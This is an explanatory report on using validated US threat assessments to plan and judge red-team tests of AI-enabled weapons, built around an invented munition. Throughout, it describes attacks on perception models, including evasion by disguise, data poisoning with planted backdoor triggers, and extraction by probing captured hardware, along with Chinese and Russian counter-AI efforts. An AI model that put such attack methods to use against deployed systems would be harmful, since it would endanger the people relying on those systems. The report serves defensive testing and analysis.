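# Using validated threat assessments to plan and judge red-team tests of AI-enabled weapons

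## AI-enabled weapons, red teams and threat assessments

An AI-enabled weapon uses machine learning for part of its work, usually to recognise what its sensors pick up. Machine learning brings weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. An enemy who changes the right detail in a scene or in the training data can make the weapon misjudge a target even though its code runs exactly as written. To find such weaknesses before buying a weapon, a military can use a red team, a group authorised to attack the system as an adversary would. In the United States, the team bases its simulated adversary on an approved intelligence document, usually a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which describes the threats that one acquisition program must expect over its life.

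A red team may have a few weeks with the weapon. A peer state, meaning one whose military and technical resources are comparable to the owner's, can study it for years, starting before the purchase and continuing for as long as the weapon stays in service. The decision to buy nevertheless rests on what the red team found. The buyer learns something definite if the team breaks the weapon, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not break it with the time and access it had. The buyer must still work out from that result what a state could do.

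Nobody can say with much confidence how vulnerable battlefield AI is today. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched *SABER* to build a model AI red team. In describing the program, officials wrote that the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". They explained that much of the research on robustness has dealt with natural degradation, as when conditions in the field drift away from those in the training data. Researchers have demonstrated deliberate attacks since at least 2014, but typically in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA has some reason to describe the gap in knowledge as wide, since it is launching a program to fill it. The risks could also be smaller or larger than laboratory results suggest, since an attack that works in a laboratory may well fail in dust and rain.

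### Where machine learning sits in a weapon

The Department of Defense (DoD) has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, but the relevant test manuals predate the change and use the older name. One of them, DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), explains that in machine learning, developers train a model on many examples and correct its errors so that it learns a procedure for finding the right answer, instead of designing that procedure themselves. The resulting model consists of numerical parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some computer-vision models, and few have a meaning that a person could interpret. Small changes in the input can change the output greatly. For these reasons, among others, the guidebook warns test teams that they cannot easily generalise from particular tests to the performance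 of the whole system. Older AI, which follows rules written by people, does not pose this problem, and the guidebook treats it as "just software".

The example munition is an invented weapon that an aircraft releases near an area where the crew expects enemy vehicles. It carries a visible-light camera and an infrared sensor that registers heat. Both feed a perception model, which picks out each object that looks like a vehicle and gives it a label (tank, missile launcher, lorry, bus) and a confidence score. Before the munition commits to a strike, conventional decision software checks that the label is on a list of permitted targets, that the object is inside the designated area, and that the confidence score meets a minimum. If no object passes, the munition comes down on empty ground. The system also includes a training pipeline, which stays on the ground at the contractor's premises and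 consists of the images, the people and tools that label them, and the computers that produce each new version of the perception model.

The example munition can fail by passing over a launcher it should have struck or by striking something it should have left alone. The first failure always helps the enemy, and the second does so whenever the munition strikes a cheap decoy.

The second sensor may help because a disguise that works on a camera may do nothing about heat, but research is mixed on whether combining different types of data helps models resist attack. According to NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, several papers found that such models resist attack somewhat better, while others found them vulnerable to attacks on all the types at once. NIST lists the question as an open challenge. Much of that work also combined images with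 text, which is quite different from pairing a camera with an infrared sensor.

### Four kinds of attack

Live fire testing assesses whether a system survives attack and does the damage it should. For AI-enabled systems, the US DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires this testing to include counter-AI techniques, which are meant to make an opponent's AI fail. It lists four: evasion, data poisoning, extraction and interrogation. Testers must also consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible entry points for an attacker. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the example munition. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

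In an evasion attack, the enemy alters what the sensors detect while the weapon is in use, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the research literature the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice, but a soldier hiding a launcher may use a disguise that looks absurd to a person, as long as the munition classifies the launcher as a lorry. NIST describes experiments with physical objects, in which printed eyeglass frames misled face recognition and stickers caused a classifier to misread road signs. Good network security gives little protection against evasion. The National Academies, writing about Air Force AI, point out that an adversary facing strong cyber defences can still attack by camouflage, concealment and deception.

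Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are building or updating the model. DoD defines it as manipulation of the data used in training, validation or testing. If an enemy corrupts the test data, the test results become unreliable too. In a particularly harmful form of poisoning, called a backdoor, the model behaves well until it meets a trigger that the attacker planted in the training data. Ordinary testing will not reveal the flaw unless the trigger happens to appear in the tests. Backdoors are also hard to carry out, since the attacker has to influence the training data and later present the trigger in the field. Influencing the data may take a spy inside the contractor's office. But if the contractor trains the example munition partly on pictures of the enemy's own vehicles, taken over the enemy's own territory, the enemy has some influence over the training data just by choosing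 what to park in the open.

Attackers use extraction and interrogation to gain knowledge. The manual's glossary defines both terms too broadly to be much help. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which would include much harmless data analysis, and interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information or responses, which would include ordinary use. NIST more narrowly defines *model extraction* as an attack that aims to learn about the model itself, such as its architecture or parameters. What DoD calls interrogation corresponds roughly to NIST's *query access*, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Using NIST's definitions, a tester can treat interrogation as querying the system and extraction as obtaining valuable information from it.

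A state could combine all four. It might recover a dud, probe it on a bench, extract enough to build a rough copy, and then use the copy to look for evasions without needing the munition or working under time pressure. A test plan that treats each kind separately will tend to miss such campaigns.

### What the attacker knows

How hard an attack is depends heavily on the access level, meaning how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit queries. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

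For the example munition, these levels depend on what an enemy has stolen, captured or observed. A state that had stolen the contractor's files would have close to white-box access. One that had captured a munition and read part of its memory would have gray-box access. One that had only watched the munition in combat would have black-box access, and less of it than a typical black-box attacker, because a munition has no public interface and, until the enemy captures one, each query requires an encounter with a live weapon. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because the attacker needs only the interfaces open to normal users, but that reasoning fits systems such as cloud services, where anyone can send a million queries.

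Testers, by contrast, can often get white-box access by asking for it. DoD makes the program manager responsible for giving them the training data and the model's technical specifications, and wants test organisations to help write contracts that also secure the trained parameters. According to NIST, testing with this access shows how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. It also partly compensates for testers having less time than a state adversary. However, it makes the test less realistic, since a weakness found with full access to the model may be one that no actual enemy would find.

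### How a red team differs from other tests

Red-teaming is a loose term. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) presents a methodology inspired by red-teaming that covers cyber vulnerabilities, adversarial machine learning and gaps in performance, the last of which requires no adversary. In an instruction on cyber red teams, DoD (2024) defines a red team more narrowly, as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's capabilities against a particular mission or capability and to demonstrate the effect on operations.

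DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) distinguishes cooperative vulnerability tests from adversarial tests. In a cooperative test, testers work overtly on anything from a single component to the full system, under conditions that they and the system's owner define. An adversarial test puts the weapon in the hands of a trained unit on a mission, with opposing forces that emulate the enemy, and measures how well the operators, defenders and equipment perform. Red teams work mainly in adversarial tests. The conditions of an adversarial test are based on the enemy's aims and abilities, and this, rather than secrecy, separates it from a cooperative test. The instruction on cyber red teams allows a team testing a system under acquisition to work openly alongside the system's owners.

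Both differ from the test machine-learning developers know best, in which they run the model on randomly drawn cases and count the errors. Suppose testers show the example munition 1,000 scenes drawn at random from the conditions they expect, and it mislabels the vehicle in 20. The observed failure rate is 2%, and the usual confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. This is a sound estimate for scenes that arise by chance.

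An enemy does not send scenes by chance. Call the ordinary failure rate *p*, the share of vehicles that the enemy disguises *q*, and the share of disguised vehicles that the munition gets wrong *s*. The failure rate in battle is then

(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *s*.

If the enemy has a disguise that works eight times in ten and puts it on half its vehicles, the rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 80%, or 41%. The thousand random scenes measured *p*. They gave no information about *q*, which the enemy decides, and almost none about *s*, because the disguise was unlikely to appear in them. If one scene in 100,000 contained it, a test of 1,000 draws would miss it 99 times in 100. Adding more random scenes narrows the estimate of *p* but does little to help estimate the rate against an enemy who uses the disguise.

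DoD's test organisations must keep an independent dataset that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. This is better than a plain random sample and will reveal a model that is merely brittle, but the people who assemble the dataset are choosing unusual cases, not looking for the case that does the most harm.

The red team's job is to search for attacks that make the weapon fail, and a half-hearted search can be worse than none if it reassures the buyer. NIST notes that the research field has a history of publishing defences that seemed sound against weak attackers but were then broken by stronger ones. The failure rate under attack, *s*, has no single true value, because it depends on what the enemy knows, what it can manufacture, and how long it has had to look for weaknesses. The rate means little unless the attacker is specified, so the threat assessment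 has to come first.

### The people involved

The program manager runs the acquisition, and under DoD's survivability manual must secure the money, schedule and red teams for testing, along with time to fix what the teams find and test again. This is slightly awkward, because a bad result would disrupt the schedule of the same manager who has to make time for the red team.

Each military service designates an operational test agency to plan and carry out the realistic trials. The agency must represent the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, using validated ones rather than inventing its own. A DoD Cyber Red Team, which the National Security Agency certifies to work on the department's networks, plays the cyber part of that adversary. That certification does not guarantee that the team knows how to deceive an infrared sensor, so a program like the example munition's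 would have to look for that skill separately.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the test agencies and oversees realistic testing of major systems. For programs on the director's oversight list, DOT&E must approve the test strategy and the individual plans, and testers must submit the final version of each plan at least 30 days before the test begins. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported cuts to the office's work in August 2026 and the end of its public reports. The Pentagon said the cuts would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Without the public reports, people outside the government will find it harder to learn how these tests turned out.

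The manuals also task a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer with issuing guidance on how to test AI. That office is now called the SIO, after a rebranding ordered by President Trump that Vincent (2026) described in November in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

Under the instruction on cyber red teams, the Defense Intelligence Agency uses all available sources to analyse the tactics of foreign cyber forces. It builds threat profiles of the relevant forces and passes intelligence on their methods to DOT&E and the red team chiefs.

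## How a validated threat assessment is written and approved

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.86 Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) governs VOLT reports. It requires programs to use intelligence in every phase of an acquisition and lists VOLT reports among the products that support those programs. According to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*, a page on a defence acquisition reference site, the VOLT report replaced the System Threat Assessment Report, which had summarised the approved threat for developers and testers.

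The detailed procedures are in two Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) documents that the government keeps on a secret network. Outsiders can learn most of the process from an unclassified guidebook and the military services' rules, including recent ones from the Air Force and Space Force.

### From request to approval

The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), which is optional guidance for program managers, describes the process. First, an acquisition intelligence analyst, who deals with the intelligence agencies on the program's behalf, files a formal request. Then a Threat Steering Group meets, which includes the program office, the analyst, tester representatives, and someone from DIA or the service's intelligence center. The group identifies the weapon's key performance parameters (the requirements it most needs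 to meet), its critical components, and the threats that could affect them.

This meeting matters a good deal for an AI-enabled weapon. If the group for the example munition lists the sensors and the warhead as critical but treats the perception model as ordinary software and forgets the training pipeline, the people writing the report will have little reason to ask whether an enemy could poison the training data. Testers take part in the meeting, so they can object then, long before the red team arrives.

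One of several specialized intelligence production centers, such as the National Air and Space Intelligence Center or the National Ground Intelligence Center, writes the report. The example munition is dropped from an aircraft but seeks out and attacks vehicles, so both of these centers would probably need to contribute to its report.

Much of the report consists of threat modules, which are reusable assessments of one class of threat, along with explanations of why each module matters to this particular program. A module on camouflage, for instance, might describe which countries have nets that hide a vehicle from both visible-light and infrared cameras, and when those countries will have them in large numbers. The same module could serve a drone program and a missile program. The VOLT report for the example munition would have to add that such nets threaten both of its sensors, so the munition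 could not rely on its infrared sensor to detect what its camera missed.

Modules save the agencies from writing the same assessment many times, and they keep programs from planning against contradictory versions of the same enemy. They also make it easy to overlook a threat that has no module. DIA keeps the modules and finished reports in a classified online library, and outsiders cannot tell whether it holds a module on counter-AI. If the library lacks something a program needs, the analyst can ask a production center to write it. If the agencies have not gathered the underlying facts either, analysts also request new collection, under the Department of the Air Force's (2025) instruction on acquisition intelligence. Either request may take a while, because the intelligence organisations are "task-saturated" and demand exceeds what they can produce, according to the Department of Defense's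 guidebook.

Finally, someone outside the writing team must validate the report. DIA does this for programs whose major decisions rest with the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and for the largest information systems. For the rest, the military service or other component that runs the program validates the report itself, according to AcqNotes. A service that wants a weapon may therefore approve the description of the enemy that the weapon will face in tests. Its intelligence staff presumably approves the report, which gives some separation from the program office, but less than DIA would.

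### What "validated" means

"Validated" is a weaker term than it sounds. An older Department of the Air Force memorandum defines a validated threat as current, published information that represents the coordinated position of the military intelligence agencies. The information must meet DIA's tradecraft standards and should generally be less than five years old. The department now defines "authoritative" intelligence similarly. The office that DoD recognises as the authority on the subject must have produced and vetted the intelligence and settled any internal disputes, using trusted tools and methods. Analysts must also follow two directives that apply to all US intelligence agencies, one on analytic rigour and one on how to cite sources.

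Validation therefore certifies that the right people wrote the assessment, that they can show where it came from, and that the agencies stand behind it. It does not certify that the forecast will come true, because nobody could certify that so far ahead. The Department of Defense's instruction requires programs to plan against the threat expected at least ten years after a system first becomes operational. If the example munition enters service in 2030 (an invented date), its planners need a picture of the enemy in 2040. As of 2026, that is 14 years away, about as long as neural networks have been winning image-recognition contests.

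The Air Force addresses this difficulty by requiring traceability. Program offices must be able to understand how analysts derived an assessment, which the instruction calls "critically important when forecasting threats that do not exist yet". For example, a forecast that counter-AI camouflage will be common by 2040 might rest on a captured prototype or on a few academic papers from the enemy's universities. The forecast could pass validation with honest sourcing in either case, but a test planner should give it very different weight depending on the evidence, and can do so only by reading how it was derived.

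A validated assessment can still be incomplete. A coordinated position contains what the agencies could agree on and source, so a suspicion held by only one agency may be left out. Counter-AI threats seem especially likely to be missed because they fall between the specialties of camouflage, electronic warfare and cyber operations. Air Force analysts who think an assessment is biased can complain through their chain of command or to an ombudsman, but they cannot report the omission of a threat that nobody has thought of.

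Despite these limits, a validated assessment is worth having. If a red team defeats the example munition with a disguise that the VOLT report attributes to a real enemy, the program manager cannot easily dismiss the result as far-fetched. The assessment also stops a program office from choosing an enemy that its weapon happens to beat.

### When the report is due

Major programs need a decision-maker's approval at three points: Milestone A for maturing the technology, Milestone B for full engineering development, and Milestone C for production. *Defense Intelligence* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that programs starting before Milestone A were expected to have their intelligence inputs by that decision. Agencies were to verify or update most of those inputs before Milestone B and again before Milestone C.

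This timetable is tied to the purchase rather than to changes in the threat, and years can pass between milestones. GAO reported that DoD believed adversaries were developing new threats faster than it could develop systems to counter them. The five-year guideline in the older Air Force memorandum would help little with a subject that changes quickly. Under that guideline, an assessment of counter-AI methods written at the start of 2022 would still count as current at the end of 2026.

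Keeping the report online partly solves this problem. Each program has a page in DIA's library where intelligence centers can post developments between milestones. They mainly post developments that cross thresholds the program has asked them to watch, so others may well wait for the next full update.

### Which programs need one

Under major capability acquisition, its traditional route for buying weapons, DoD sorts programs into acquisition categories I to III, largely by cost. A program reaches category I if DoD expects to spend more than $525 million on research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars. According to AcqNotes, programs in all three categories need a VOLT report unless the official who makes the milestone decisions waives it. Similar programs can sometimes share a report, but a program on DOT&E's oversight list needs its own,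 and both that official and DOT&E must agree to any waiver.

Among the faster routes, middle tier acquisition aims to produce a prototype or field a proven technology within five years. The urgent route, under the Department of the Air Force's *DoDI 5000.81_DAFI63-147* (2025), serves needs that the military can meet in less than two years. The software route aims to deliver usable releases within a year. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, programs on these routes do not need a VOLT report unless they are on DOT&E's list, though one can still be valuable if the intelligence agencies have time to write it. The guidebook does expect every program, whatever its route, to use intelligence products such as VOLT reports when it plans its cybersecurity.

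A program without a VOLT report can ask its own analyst for a substitute. The analyst compiles it from finished intelligence, open sources and raw reporting, and nobody validates it. The guidebook reasonably treats this as better than nothing. The substitute may be more up to date than a VOLT report, because the analyst does not have to wait for a production center, but it carries less authority. If the example munition took the middle tier route, relied on such a substitute and failed its red-team test, the contractor could argue that one analyst had invented the threat.

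Even on the traditional route, a program can be approved to skip the VOLT report, because it is a regulatory document. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.85 Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) lets a program manager propose which regulatory documents the program will use, and the decision-maker approves the selection in writing. Documents required by statute can be waived only if the statute allows it. The Air Force does require programs to record any waiver of a regulatory document in their acquisition strategy, where a tester can find it.

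### Critical intelligence parameters

A VOLT report also contains critical intelligence parameters. Each is a threshold in an adversary's capability beyond which the program's ability to do its job would be endangered. For example, a missile built to pierce a certain thickness of armour may fail once the enemy fields tanks with thicker armour. The Department of the Air Force wants the parameters to specify quantities, types of equipment and technical characteristics, and gives armour thickness and radar cross-section as examples. Program staff and intelligence centers are supposed to write them soon after settling the key performance parameters, which they are meant to protect.

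A parameter for the example munition can be worked out from the invented numbers used earlier. Suppose the munition must correctly identify at least 85% of enemy launchers, so its failure rate may not exceed 15%. It fails on 2% of undisguised launchers and on 80% of launchers that carry the enemy's best disguise. If *q* is the share of launchers with the disguise, the munition reaches its limit when

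(1 − *q*) × 2% + *q* × 80% = 15%.

This gives *q* = 13/78, or one in six. The critical intelligence parameter would then be roughly that the adversary has fitted more than one in six of its launchers with a disguise that defeats the munition at least eight times in ten. An adversary with 120 launchers would cross the threshold when it disguised its twenty-first.

A weaker disguise would have to be more common to do the same harm. If it worked 40% of the time, it would need to cover just over a third of the launchers. If it worked less than 15% of the time, the munition would stay within its limit even if every launcher were disguised.

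Intelligence analysts may be able to estimate how many launchers carry a disguise, perhaps from satellite photographs, but they cannot observe how often the disguise works. Unlike the thickness of armour, which is the same whichever missile hits it, the disguise's success rate depends as much on the munition's perception model as on the disguise itself. The program therefore has to reproduce the disguise and test the munition against it to know whether the enemy has crossed the threshold.

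The threshold also changes whenever the contractor retrains the model. If a new version cut the disguise's success rate from 80% to 40%, the enemy could disguise twice as many launchers before the munition missed its requirement. A new version could also raise the disguise's success rate, which would lower the threshold. A parameter for an AI-enabled weapon therefore has to specify the model version it applies to, and the program has to recalculate it when the version changes.

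Some thresholds matter even more but are harder to monitor. An enemy that obtained the perception model's files would gain nearly white-box access, and US intelligence might be unable to detect that this had happened. The program could instead choose an indicator that is easier to see, such as the enemy's recovery of an intact munition. It would already have done some of the necessary analysis, because the Department of Defense's instruction requires programs to analyse how an enemy might learn critical information through reverse engineering.

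### When an adversary crosses the threshold

The Department of the Air Force directs its intelligence centers to monitor the parameters continuously, review them from time to time, forecast breaches, and notify programs when one occurs. The stated goal is for programs to adapt early enough that no adversary ever breaches a parameter. But the instruction makes continuous monitoring depend on resources and calls for forecasts only "as able", so a program manager who has heard nothing cannot be certain that no breach has occurred.

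If a breach occurs, the program manager must convene the Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to a weapon's requirements and any technical changes likely to affect its cost or schedule. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can also review the breach with the program office and the weapon's sponsor, and recommend a response.

For the example munition, the cheapest response would probably be to retrain the perception model on pictures of disguised launchers. Adding a third kind of sensor would cost far more and delay production. The board might also consider a different tactic, such as releasing two munitions at each target, though a disguise that fools one munition will often fool an identical one. Lowering the 85% requirement would remove the breach without improving the munition's performance. A breach does not by itself stop the purchase, and the people deciding how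 to respond have a schedule to meet.

### Two reviews in fiscal 2025

VOLT reports are classified, so the public rarely learns how anyone uses them. In one exception, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes reviews of two VOLT reports that the office of the same name worked on in fiscal 2025. DOT&E and DIA have run TETRA jointly since 2000.

One review covered a program on the oversight list that DOT&E did not identify by name. TETRA checked the report against evolving cyber threats and looked at weaknesses introduced by newer technologies, including AI and machine learning, 5G networks and cloud computing. Test planners were to use the revised report to decide how to assess the system's ability to withstand cyberattack.

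This is good evidence that DOT&E now thinks threat assessments should cover machine learning, but weaker evidence that VOLT reports cover counter-AI well, because DOT&E gave no details of what TETRA found or changed, and the description treats AI as a cybersecurity matter throughout. A report revised along those lines might thoroughly cover theft of the example munition's training data but leave out a painted sheet over a launcher, which involves no computer.

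The other review concerned the Missile Defense System, the US network of sensors and interceptors against missiles. TETRA identified emerging threats to include in the system's VOLT report, which guides operational and live fire testing and helps decide which threat surrogates to develop. TETRA also gathered DOT&E's concerns and passed them to the report's author at the intelligence production center to make the report more useful. DOT&E did not specify the concerns. The episode suggests that a validated report can satisfy the intelligence agencies without meeting all of the testers' needs.

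DOT&E's public reports have since ended, so outsiders may not get a comparable account of later reviews.

### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

Since August 2025 the Pentagon has dismantled the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which it approved requirements for new weapons. A new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced it on January 15, 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff. In its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, the Pentagon also gave priority to weapons that meet its needs sooner, even when they do not meet every requirement.

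The VOLT requirement appears to still apply after these changes. It is part of the acquisition rules, whereas JCIDS was a process for setting requirements, so abolishing JCIDS did not remove it. DAU's log lists no revision of the acquisition intelligence instruction since 2020. However, DoD amended its broader instruction on acquisition routes in April 2026, and further changes could follow.

The reforms have nevertheless disrupted some of the procedures around the report. The 2020 instruction relies on JCIDS rules for the Joint Chiefs' review of breached parameters, and the Air Force's 2025 instruction cites the JCIDS manual on how to monitor them. New programs need replacements for both the rules and the manual. The emphasis on speed may matter more in the long run. If more weapons take the fast routes, fewer will need a VOLT report, even if the rule itself doesn't change. AI-enabled weapons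 could plausibly take those routes, since their software changes too quickly for the traditional one.

A service can require more than the general guidebook, which strongly encourages programs on every route to request intelligence support but does not require it. The Space Force's February 2026 instruction requires analysts at its rapid-buying office to request a "tailored VOLT", a threat assessment adjusted to a fast program's needs, for every new acquisition. The instruction also keeps programs already in JCIDS under transitional rules and moves new ones to the replacement process.

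In April the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026) added two intelligence certifications. The service's intelligence chief must certify that threat intelligence informed a requirement, and later that the acquisition strategy takes account of it. Both certifications apply on every acquisition route. A requirement's sponsors should also identify emerging technologies that would seriously degrade the planned capability if an adversary fielded them, a description that fits counter-AI well.

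The memorandum, citing Joint Staff guidance, calls the thresholds "Capability Intelligence Parameters" instead of "Critical Intelligence Parameters." Both names are abbreviated CIP, and a test planner may find both in documents about a single program. The memorandum applies only to the Space Force and lapses in April 2027 unless the service writes it into a permanent instruction first.

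## What is known about states' efforts to defeat military AI

Because VOLT reports are classified, outsiders cannot read what US intelligence has concluded about counter-AI. They have to rely on what China and Russia publish or do openly, and on how Western researchers interpret it. Most of this material concerns China, and little of it covers Russia, even though Russia is the one fighting a war.

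Evidence can concern an adversary's intent, capability or resources, and people often confuse the three. For the example munition, an enemy has the intent if it wants to fool weapons of this kind, the capability if it has something that would work, and the resources if it has committed enough people, money and equipment to do it on a large scale. A state can easily have one without the others. An officer's published article on corrupting training data is some evidence of intent but almost none of capability.

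### An adversary's own use of AI

Most writing on Chinese military AI is about how China will use AI itself, but readers can mistake it for evidence of counter-AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) says Pentagon officials saw China invest in unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns during 2024. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), likewise covers how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, hopes to integrate AI into its own operations.

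None of this shows whether China can make the example munition mistake a launcher for a lorry. An army could have excellent AI without ever having tried to defeat anyone else's, and some means of defeating it, such as a good camouflage net, require no AI. China's strength in AI is still evidence of resources, since engineers who build AI could also work on defeating it. Pentagon officials wrote that China's policy of tying civilian research to military needs gives the PLA continuous support from universities and companies.

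This section excludes work on AI and deception that isn't aimed at an adversary's AI. A 2024 Chinese study describes how an underwater drone could detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship, but the AI at risk of being deceived is China's own. The section also excludes the PLA's interest in deepfakes, because deepfakes are mainly meant to fool people.

### What forces have done

Actions are usually the best evidence of intent, because training for something takes time and equipment. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red force scattered decoy guns across the range, along with devices that imitated the traces sensors pick up from units and troops. The decoys and devices fooled the Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue fired on what appeared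 to be Red's artillery and seemed to destroy it. The firing revealed Blue's positions, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

The exercise is good evidence that the PLA intends to fool AI-assisted targeting, and it shows that at least one unit has the equipment to try. It is weaker evidence that the PLA can do so. The PLA builds its Blue forces to imitate the US military, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), but outsiders don't know how closely Blue's targeting software resembled American software, and fooling poor software would prove little. The ruse might also have worked on human gunners without AI. The explanation itself may be unreliable, because it came from the winning commander, and one of the PLA's most senior generals complained in March 2024 about false reports to the leadership.

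A second case is more ambiguous. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills and had its pilots tell them apart. The PLA evidently takes decoys seriously, but it was practising how to avoid being fooled by them.

Wartime evidence should be better still, and the best-known example is Russian. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of bombers at Engels air base. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that putting tyres on an aircraft's wings, for example, makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. A missile that compares its camera images with stored pictures of its target might have the same difficulty. The tyres may also have been meant to protect the aircraft from small drones, so they only suggest an intent to defeat image matching. It is not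 publicly known whether they have ever saved a bomber from a missile. The method takes hardly any resources, which is a large part of why the example is worrying.

The other Russian evidence is only distantly related to weapons. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, describes how the Russian-linked Pravda Network places manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may then scrape it into the training data of language models. The network clearly has the resources to publish a great deal, but its operators may care more about human readers than about training data. The example munition's perception model learns from pictures of vehicles, so false articles would not affect it. However, INSS also mentions manipulation of LAION, a public collection of images used to train vision models. A contractor that built its perception model from a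 public vision model could inherit some of that risk.

China doesn't necessarily know what Russia knows. Pentagon officials judge that mutual distrust likely prevents the two from cooperating in areas that either considers sensitive. China can see tyres on a Russian bomber by satellite, but it would find it harder to learn about a method that Russia keeps in a laboratory.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

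A request for bids is better evidence than an article because someone has set aside money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests it describes are overwhelmingly for the PLA's own use of AI, such as finding submarines, combining data from different sensors and supporting commanders' decisions. The closest to counter-AI are requests for jamming. The PLA asked for AI-enabled tools to detect and interfere with satellite communication signals, and for a library of algorithms for communication interference. The study describes no request for a way to fool an opponent's perception model.

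That absence is weak evidence, mostly because of how the study selected documents. It counted a request only if it supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. An order for camouflage nets or inflatable launchers would not qualify, however well they worked against AI. The study also excludes classified documents and leaves most requests involving robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. But it describes the PLA as strikingly open in asking for sensitive things, including tools for tracking satellites and making deepfakes. If the PLA were buying attacks on perception models from commercial companies in the same way, one might have expected at least some trace of it in the documents.

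Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experimental. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything that the projects produced. Their findings will be hard for other researchers to check because the documents are no longer online and they withheld references to individual ones.

According to Defense One, Chinese companies sell a range of camouflage and decoys. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that hides an object from radar, infrared and visible-light sensors together. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Yangzhou Spark offers nets, coatings and devices that simulate signatures. The PLA could therefore probably equip many units with existing products. But the advertisements don't prove that the PLA has ordered any, and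 companies that sell camouflage have a reason to exaggerate how well it works.

### Doctrine and the official press

Official doctrine ought to be strong evidence of intent, since commanders train and plan by it, but the PLA keeps its top-level strategic guidelines secret. The parts of its thinking that are known in outline would fit counter-AI well. Chinese doctrine calls for paralysing an opponent by striking critical points such as sensors, communications and command systems. Its core operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, involves finding and exploiting weak points in the US military's operational system. A perception model that misreads disguised vehicles is such a weak point, but whether the PLA means to attack such models has to be inferred from the general concept.

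Doctrine may also lag well behind practice. The PLA issues doctrine in generations, and the current one began in November 2020, 21 years after the previous one. Chinese military leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn.

Much of what outsiders describe as China's counter-AI doctrine comes from PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. In May 2025 it published an article, summarised by Defense One, that divides an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. Attacks on data include planting corrupted examples, which American testers would call poisoning. They also include using coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another, or even its engine vibration, which the testers would call evasion. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots.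 Attacks on computing power range from bombing data centres to filling the air with electromagnetic noise.

An article in an official newspaper presumably reflects views that the leadership finds acceptable, which makes it better evidence of intent than one officer's opinion. But it is not an order, and it contains no evidence that any of the methods work. PLA Daily (2020) had already warned, in an opinion column about the dangers of using AI in war, that algorithms based on big data remain fragile when fed poisoned data. That column shows awareness of the weakness but not a plan to exploit it.

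Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) quotes Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, as saying that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". That seems a fair description of what the PLA discusses and practises, but how much it can do is harder to judge. SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) warns that there is often a significant gap between PLA doctrine and the effectiveness of PLA capabilities. That paper deals with Chinese writing on the use of algorithms in influence operations, but there is no obvious reason for counter-AI to be an exception.

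### Military journals and academic research

The most technical Chinese evidence is a 2024 study by PLA researchers, which lists data pollution, reversal, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks among the ways to disable an opponent's AI without destroying it. Other PLA analysts urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in ways those algorithms would not predict. The 2024 study clearly draws on the research literature. Most of its list would look familiar in a Western survey of the field, and outsiders cannot tell whether it came from one.

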